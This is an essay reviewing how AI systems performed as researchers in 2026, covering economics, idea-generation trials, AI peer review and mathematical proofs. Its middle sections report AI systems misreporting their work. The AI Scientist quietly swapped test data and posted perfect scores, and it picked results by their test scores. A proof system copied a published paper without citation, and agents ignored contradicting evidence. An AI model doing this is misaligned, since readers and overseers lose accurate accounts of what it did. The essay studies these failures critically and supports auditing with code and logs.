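In economics, two comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. The first, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026), compares 912 AI papers with 41 human papers from two leading economics journals. The AI papers come from a University of Zurich project in which language models chose their own policy questions, collected and analysed data, and wrote up the results. In the project's own tournament, the human papers won 82.9 per cent of their match-ups. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on the quality of both the idea and the execution.

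The second is a study by Serafin Grundl, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). AI systems and human economists were given the same tasks, estimating the effect of one thing on another. Their typical estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme ones. In the final ranking, all three AI systems finished above the human researchers.

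The most likely explanation is that Grundl supplied the research question and the Zurich project didn't. Li attributes about 71 per cent of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29 per cent to the execution. About three-quarters of the AI papers, but only a quarter or so of the human papers, used the same basic design, which compares how an outcome changed in a group affected by a policy with how it changed in a group that wasn't. The choice of human papers also matters, since Li's came from leading journals and had already been selected over most competing submissions.

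Language models did the judging in both studies, so neither shows what economists would think. The most impressive recent numbers have the same limitation. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that starts from a published machine learning paper and tries to improve on its method. It succeeded on 86 of 107 papers, with an average improvement of 25 per cent. An AI reviewer gave its write-ups higher scores than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences.

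The review scores are weaker evidence than the benchmark results. ScientistTwo revises each paper, running extra experiments where needed, until its own simulated reviewer gives it a good enough score. It should therefore do well with other AI reviewers whether or not human experts would agree. Beating a published method on a benchmark is much closer to an advance, because other people can run the code. But the system tries many ideas and keeps those that beat the published score, so some of the improvement could be luck unless it holds up on fresh data.

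The *AI Philosophy Competition* asked for primarily AI-generated essays by 31 October 2026. Its judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and results are due at the end of January. The judges will compare the AI essays with one another, so the winner need not be as good as a philosopher's essay.

Reviews done without language models are becoming hard to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 papers that year. Some reviewers were banned from using language models, while others could use them in limited ways. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted to using one anyway. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but researchers who test AI papers on human reviewers now have to make sure that the reviewers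 don't use language models themselves.

### What closer inspection found

Luo and colleagues looked behind the finished papers. They ran The AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle they had made up, so that the models couldn't have met it in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues watched for four kinds of failure:

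- Inappropriate benchmark selection: testing a method on easy data sets, which makes it look better than it is.
- Data leakage: letting a method learn from the data that will later test it.
- Metric misuse: reporting whichever measure of success looks best.
- Post-hoc selection bias: trying many versions and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

The AI Scientist was biased towards easy data sets. When it was given the best previous score on each one, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 per cent when it wasn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four data sets on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice.

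To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent in three of twenty runs. In those runs it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and had not looked at the test answers. The papers did not always mention the replacement, and when they didn't, a reader would have no reason to suspect that the perfect score came from a different test.

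Both systems made arbitrary choices about which measures to use. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes substituted measures of its own. There was no sign that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

Post-hoc selection was the most serious problem. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and pick one to take further. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate that did worst in development had the best test score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the best candidate 82 per cent of the time and never the worst. Afterwards, it picked the worst 49 per cent of the time. Test data is supposed to show how a method performs on examples that played no part in choosing it, so a test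 score is no longer good evidence of this once the system has used it to choose.

These were new runs on an artificial task, and one of the language models inside The AI Scientist was different. They show that the system can produce these faults and that a reviewer could easily miss them, but they don't show that the workshop paper had any of them.

How easily a reviewer can spot flaws in AI research depends on what the reviewer gets to see. For each kind of failure, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit 200 projects, half of them flawed. With only the paper, the model judged 51.4 per cent of the projects correctly, no better than guessing. When it also had the code and the logs of everything the AI system had tried, it judged 74.0 per cent correctly. The share of flawed projects it caught rose from 47 to 78 per cent, but it still wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the sound ones.

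Human auditors might do better or worse. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the flaws by editing the code and logs, so those flaws were almost bound to be hard to find in the paper. But the code and logs are where such flaws occur in practice, and their recommendation that journals require both with any AI-generated paper seems right to me.

AI may be able to do part of this checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers could consult each paper's code and the wider literature. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6 per cent of papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human reviewers but were also wrong more often.

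An editor can also question the author. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who did so. The editor asked basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, and some authors could not answer. That is a good reason not to publish their papers yet, though it doesn't prove that a machine wrote them.

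### How much an acceptance can show

A single acceptance is weak evidence of quality even for a human-written paper, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. If reviewers treat AI-written papers the same way, one accepted at such a conference has roughly even odds of being accepted again by different reviewers.

The acceptance rate also limits how strongly acceptance indicates that a paper is an advance, even if reviewers never disagree. Suppose that one submission in ten is an advance and that reviewers accept all the advances. A workshop that takes 70 papers out of 100 then accepts 10 advances and 60 other papers, so an accepted paper has at most a 14 per cent chance of being an advance, compared with 10 per cent for any submission. At a conference that takes 32 out of 100, the chance is at most 31 per cent. In general, if a share $p$ of submissions are advances and the venue accepts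 a share $r$ of all submissions, the chance that an accepted paper is an advance can't exceed $p/r$.

The workshop result shows that by 2025 a system could take a broad topic, produce working experiments and write a paper that three specialists thought worth presenting, with no human editing. SCIgen's nonsense papers could not have passed that kind of review. The reviewers' scores are also some evidence that the question was reasonable and that the paper had no obvious mistake.

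Reviewers who see only the paper can't tell whether the code did what the paper described or how many failed attempts came before it. In a more informative trial, researchers would decide in advance how many papers the AI would write, submit all of them, and give reviewers the code and logs. After the reviewers had decided, another group would rerun the experiments.

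## Controlled trials of ideas and of unpublished problems

Several research groups have run trials with controls like these. Each trial isolates one part of research, such as proposing an idea or proving a theorem, so polished writing can't make up for weak research.

### Ideas before and after execution

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people with ideas from an AI system. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which one person can research in a few months. Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each, and the AI system wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing, so in effect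 the AI proposals already passed as human before the main comparison began.

The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, and removed near-duplicates. The model then ranked the rest in a tournament, picking the better of two ideas in each match. The 79 expert reviewers, who didn't know where any proposal came from, rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. The AI ideas may have been slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to tell.

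The follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they knew. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers could change details such as the choice of data set, but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing whose idea each was.

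| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence. Counting by project is more cautious and better, because four reviews of one bad project provide little more evidence about AI ideas in general than one review does.

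Careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups and thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely. The people with AI ideas did spend less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113.

When reviewers score an idea's effectiveness before anyone has tried it, they have to imagine the experiment and guess how well the method will do, whereas reviewers of a finished project can look at the results. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of finished projects also considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had missed. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a full point, although the methods had not changed.

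The tournament may have made things worse, because a system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those that sound best will tend to keep the ones that promise too much. The human researchers had submitted only one idea each. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that the AI ideas reviewers had found more exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting afterwards.

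These results all come from a 2024 model. Google's 2026 system, ScientistTwo, improved on 86 of 107 published methods, which suggests that newer systems produce more ideas that work, although ScientistTwo tries many ideas and keeps the best. The reason for testing ideas before praising them still applies to newer models.

### Borrowed ideas and similar ideas

A reviewer may call an idea novel only because they haven't seen the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore asked 13 experts to read 50 research documents written by language models and look for existing work that resembled them. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased the method of an earlier paper or borrowed heavily from one, without giving credit. People told to look for copying will find more of it than people who aren't, but Gupta and Pruthi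 also checked the cases with the original papers' authors.

An idea can also be new to the literature and still be the same one that every other laboratory gets from its AI system. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested for this by giving 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI two tasks based on 102 papers from materials science and biology. In the first, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them, so agreement between models was a good sign. In the second, it read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend the work, so the answers should have varied much more.

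Bisht and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 for identical meaning. On the second task, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64 for the materials papers and 0.69 for the biology papers. Repeated answers from a single model were only slightly more similar, at 0.72 and 0.76 respectively.

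They also used a measure called the Vendi score to calculate how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten effectively contained. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, ten with nothing in common score 10, and ten in which every pair has a similarity of 0.72 score about 3. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. For the biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

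Hypotheses that extend the same paper are bound to resemble each other, and those of ten human scientists might overlap a lot too, so the scores would be more informative alongside scores for people. But the comparison between one model and ten doesn't require human scores, and it shows that a laboratory gains less than one extra distinct hypothesis by consulting nine more models.

Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't rule out other causes, such as the models' training on the same papers. The system in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues also repeated itself. Only about 5 per cent of its 4,000 ideas per topic remained after it removed near-duplicates.

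A poor first idea matters less if the system drops it when results contradict it. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised a contradicted belief in only 26 per cent.

### First Proof

In mathematics, a trial can continue to a finished result, because experts can check a proof without a laboratory. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but never published or posted the answers.

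The founders released ten such problems in February 2026, with the answers encrypted online, and gave the public a week to work on them. They wanted to know what AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026). But they couldn't check how much help each system had received, and they didn't grade the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was untidy. The February batch therefore has no reliable success rate.

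For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks drafts. Each system had one attempt at each of ten problems and 24 hours for the whole set. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting solutions, with two or three referees for each.

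A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

The design rules out most of the usual doubts about AI successes in mathematics:

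- Remembered answers: the proofs had never been online, and contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if its provider kept no data.
- Hidden failures: the organisers fixed the ten problems in advance and published every result.
- Human help: nobody could intervene once a system had started.
- Hidden costs: the organisers recorded what each system spent.
- Prejudice: referees saw the solutions under random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.

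According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems, answers missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more received a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last one. A single attempt cost between $8 and $951.

How long a problem had taken its contributors was a poor guide to whether a machine could solve it. The only problem that no system solved was in geometry, and it had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. One system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations that had taken three specialists four or five weeks, and it used a different method that impressed the referees.

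Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by twisting a strip once and joining its ends. He had recently published a solution to the original question, and he chose the variant so that a machine would have to find its own proof or understand his well enough to translate it. Three systems solved the variant, all by translating his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, even keeping his labels for points, but never cited it. The referees judged this solution correct but said a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a person had submitted it.

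The other problem concerned weighted coin flips. Some coins have a total weight of 1, and each lands heads with probability $p$. The problem was to find the values of $p$ for which the chance that the heads weigh at least $p$ is at least $p$, however the weight is divided among the coins. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had noticed a link to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers and used it to prove the inequality for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. One system proved it for $p = 1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p = 2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. The result for $2/k$ appears to be new, so this was a small advance. But the system missed the link to the conjecture, even though the main tool in its proof was almost a restatement of that conjecture.

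In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. This time, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 counted as a correct solution (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A wrong answer could lose points, while declining to answer scored zero.

| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
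| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | On its own | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in June, at lower cost. The extra software in a harness is expensive and doesn't always help. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888, about fifty times as much. MerLean, built on the same model, solved three fewer. Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. The referees thought it was generally less capable than the best model of December 2025.

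The June results therefore no longer reflect what AI can do, but the improvement is hard to measure exactly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Citations were still a weakness in October, when referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

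When an AI system solves a First Proof problem, the result is seldom an advance in itself, because the contributor had already solved the problem. But it is good evidence that the system could make an advance if somebody gave it a suitable open problem. Finding a suitable problem is a large part of the work, and in First Proof people do that part. The systems receive a precise question that a mathematician has already found worth asking and that has a proof of at most 8 pages, or 12 in the October batch. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions.

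### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems are a more direct test, because solving one adds to what is known. But the answers are hard to mark, since there is no known solution to compare them with.

One way around this is to choose problems whose answer is an object that a computer can check, such as a particular graph or algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, took this approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The collection also grades problems by significance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). But most open problems require a general proof, so they don't fit this format. Epoch AI also thinks that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in the collection have no solution of the required kind.

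The alternative is to require a proof in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, May 2026) reports on a system that tried 353 open statements based on questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The system settled nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

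Lean guarantees that these results are correct, but not that they matter. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had criticised using the problems to measure AI for this reason. Many of the ones that AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques. Some of the 353 statements were only parts or variants of a problem. By Bloom's count, the nine that the system settled amounted to four complete problems and parts or variants of three others.

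Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) drew up a better list in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He required that a human solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without internet access.

This trial comes closest of those here to the test of advance. The conjectures were open, so a solution would be new. Lean checks that the solution is correct, and Bloom had judged the conjectures' importance before anybody knew which ones a machine could solve. The judgment was his alone, as he says, and it favours his own interests. An important question can also have a simple answer that contains no new idea.

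An early version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none. GPT-6 Astra also settled a third, but the organisers didn't count it because the model had gone over the budget, which they had set using an older model's prices. This third problem was the oldest on Erdős's list, from 1931, when he was 18. The problem is how tightly one can pack whole numbers so that no two groups of them have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce sixteen different sums. Erdős thought that no set of $n$ such numbers could have a largest member much smaller than $2^n$, but the model showed that the largest member can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes.

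Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets. In all, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It settled two of them every time it tried. It failed to settle another 56 in a total of 172 attempts. This suggests that repeating the same attempt would not have settled many more, though the budgets varied too much to be sure.

The other four models may have scored low partly because of the format. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library doesn't contain yet.

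People solved more of the list within weeks, most likely with a good deal of help from AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a single OpenAI release that month. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released full or partial solutions to 372, or 9 per cent. Neither figure is comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 2 out of 68, because the budgets and problems were different, but that score is already out of date as a limit on what AI can do.

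### Rediscovering the past

If a machine can't yet make a new discovery, it might at least repeat an old one. The obstacle is that language models have read about the old ones. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposes to remove it by testing systems that have never been trained on human knowledge. They would get only mathematical tools and a source of data, and would have to:

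1. infer from the positions of objects in the night sky that the planets orbit the sun, along with Kepler's three laws of their motion;
2. find the laws of inertia and of acceleration under gravity by experimenting in the video game Minecraft;
3. find the equation that governs a vibrating string;
4. find Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism from a simulator;
5. invent a method for solving differential equations numerically that is at least as accurate as a standard one from the end of the nineteenth century;
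6. invent Huffman coding, an efficient way to store text as zeros and ones;
7. invent a fast method for sorting a list.

On the third and fourth tests, the system would also have to come up with the main ideas of calculus, because otherwise it could just try equations of the right form until one fitted.

Yin chose discoveries that a system could make on a computer from limited data, so the tests exclude chemistry, biology and geology. Somebody also has to choose the data, and that choice gives the system a lot of help. Kepler, for example, had no library that supplied the position of any planet at any moment. In Margaret Boden's terms, a system that passed would show only psychological novelty, as BACON did. Yin accepts this and compares the tests to beating a good Go player of a thousand years ago, as a step towards beating the best player today.

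The tests also exclude every current language model, because all of them learn from human writing. A less drastic version would train a language model only on text from before a particular discovery and then see whether it could make the discovery. This is a fairer comparison, because a physicist in 1904 had also read the existing literature. But there is far less text from before 1905 than today's models need, and a later editor's footnote could give away the answer. Whoever asks the question also knows, unlike the physicist in 1904, which puzzle turned out to be important.

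### Predicting advances

Researchers can also keep a model from recalling the answer by asking about discoveries made after its training data ends. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields. For each advance, they asked six models whether it would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, how the model itself would go about it, and when it would happen.

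| Advances after the model's training data ends | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 52% correct | 49% correct | 50% |
| Which of four approaches? | 53% correct | 79% correct | 25% |
| Quality of the model's own approach | 3.3 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 | |
| Typical error in the date | 26 months late | 6.5 months late | |

GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023 and GPT-5.4's in August 2025, so the two models answered questions about different sets of advances. Even so, the newer model was probably much better at recognising a promising approach but no better at predicting whether a result would occur.

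The first question is hard because Wu and colleagues made the false claims by altering true ones. One real study found that a type of drug strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on their breathing and hearts. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, then accepted an altered claim that the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief. Researchers run such experiments because they don't know the answer, so an expert might have guessed wrong too.

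People did better than GPT-4o when both were given the same background material. They were right about whether an advance would happen 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent. But the comparison covered only 100 advances, all in AI, and many had already happened when the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but people may half-remember a result without realising it. GPT-4o was also the oldest of the six models. GPT-5.4's score on choosing an approach suggests that it might have matched the human participants on that task.

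The models also did little better on advances that predated their training cutoff, which they could have read about. Their poor scores on later advances may therefore reflect trouble with this style of question as well as a lack of foresight.

When the models proposed their own approaches, a language model rated most of them as fairly feasible but not very similar to the approach that had worked. GPT-5.4 scored highest for similarity, with 3.3 out of 10. This is a harsh way to grade proposals, because a problem can have more than one solution and nobody tested the models' approaches.

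The clearest pattern was that all six models predicted advances, including those in AI, would come later than they did. In April 2026, the best score on a test of how well AI systems operate a computer was 79.6 per cent, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when a system would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

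## Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematicians also underestimated the pace of AI's progress. In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows that progress closely, put the models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. He considered them weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory, saying in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that they were "just not that good" in those fields. Ten months later, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory.

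### The unit-distance conjecture

Litt's estimate was out of date by May. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among $n$ points in a plane. The corners of a square with sides of length 1, for example, include four pairs exactly 1 apart. On a large square grid with the right spacing, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more, and that the maximum is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

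An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture during a routine evaluation. For infinitely many values of $n$, its proof constructs an arrangement with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. However small $\delta$ is, the ratio of pairs in these arrangements to pairs in the grid grows without limit as $n$ increases. The original proof didn't give a value for $\delta$, according to the passage from OpenAI's announcement in the forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (tedsanders).

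People supplied the problem and later much of the explanation. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that OpenAI published commentary from Litt, Timothy Gowers, Noga Alon and other experts. They could also trace how the model reached the result, because it had written out its reasoning as it worked.

By early August, an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant problems, some of which Aaronson lists in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One concerned games in which the players share entangled quantum particles but can't talk to each other. The problem was to determine how fast their chance of winning every round shrinks as they play more rounds at once, if they can't be sure of winning a single round. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on this as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*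 (Yuen, 2026), he writes that the new results affected him personally in a way the earlier announcements had not. His reaction is good evidence that the problem mattered, since he had chosen to work on it long before a machine solved it.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that blowup can happen.

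Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results from his work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had proved blowup for several other fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they held back another result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because the Lean check had not finished.

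Buckmaster and Alpöge followed a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tao (2026) explains that it starts from one solution and repeatedly adds small, localised ripples of higher frequency. The slower motion amplifies each ripple exponentially until it dominates the flow, and then the next round begins. On similar equations, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an external force that was not fully smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a smooth force, so roughness in the force cannot be the cause of the blowup.

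OpenAI formalised its whole result in Lean, but Lean checks only the Lean proof, which can differ from the accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written proof of blowup does not correspond to its Lean proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem on its own, but a reader who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

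The main reason to solve this problem was to learn why the answer is true. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would hardly change how anyone models the weather, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do. He worried that a mainly AI-generated solution might settle the question but spoil it as a source of further advances.

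The next solution was a little more encouraging. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says their general strategy is clear and follows an approach that specialists had expected to work. The strategy is to use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. He adds that their paper still needs work before it is a professionally written proof.

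### The dispute over credit

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that the September announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed. Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 chess match in which a computer beat the world champion.

For Buckmaster and Alpöge's own September results, it is fairly clear that people devised the strategy and that people and AI carried it out together. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, says that they built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and that AI contributed significantly to the arguments. Buckmaster and Alpöge then spent weeks reworking those arguments, though they had to publish sooner than planned.

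Credit for OpenAI's proof is harder to assign, because the finished proof would look much the same wherever the strategy came from. If the model had read published papers on the strategy, the proof should cite them, as any mathematician's should. If someone at the company suggested the strategy, or passed on an idea from unpublished work, that person or the idea's source deserves a share of the credit. If the model found the strategy itself, the company's description of the result as AI-generated is accurate.

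A dated record of the work could distinguish them. It would include every prompt, the papers and notes the model could consult, and the drafts in which each main idea first appeared. Ross King's criteria for a machine discovery require this kind of record, and *From Solvers to Research* recommends judging the whole workflow, including human interventions and computing resources, rather than the final proof alone. Researchers could learn even more by giving the same model the problem without the disputed suggestions and seeing whether it still found a proof. They couldn't remove the influence of published papers in its training data, so how much those papers contributed would remain uncertain.

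### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. (Quanta Magazine counted 377, according to Torres.) Most of the results came from a single prompt each, so people chose the problems but mostly didn't guide the solutions.

One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which every variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that even if some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the rules, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent can be as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, which computer scientists think no fast algorithm can solve. (The same holds for percentages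 closer to 100 and to 0, if there are enough values to choose from.)

The conjecture matters because, if true, it would limit how well fast algorithms can solve many practical problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

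In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) prints the first reactions to the paper from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for her whole career. She wrote that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for the main properties of one component, the model had to assemble them from claims scattered across the paper.

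She was much more positive about the mathematics, and wrote, "And of course there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens". The proof uses a strange new code, a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The code resembles neither of the two that specialists would have expected. OpenAI had also proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture.

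A referee who judged this paper by its writing would have rejected it. But there was also a Lean proof, so Aaronson was fairly sure the result was correct before anyone understood it. Only some of the 372 results had a Lean proof. In November, Kevin Buzzard noted that many of the October proofs had not yet gone through two of his four checks, which test whether the code proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

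According to Aaronson, about a dozen of the results could each have been the result of the year in its area. None had a direct practical use that he knew of. For example, one paper gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For $n$ measurements, the method takes fewer than the roughly $n \log n$ steps that the best methods had needed since the 1960s, but it lowers the exponent on the logarithm only from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Aaronson expects no one to use the algorithm soon. He thinks the ideas behind it and the other results could have many uses once mathematicians understand them.

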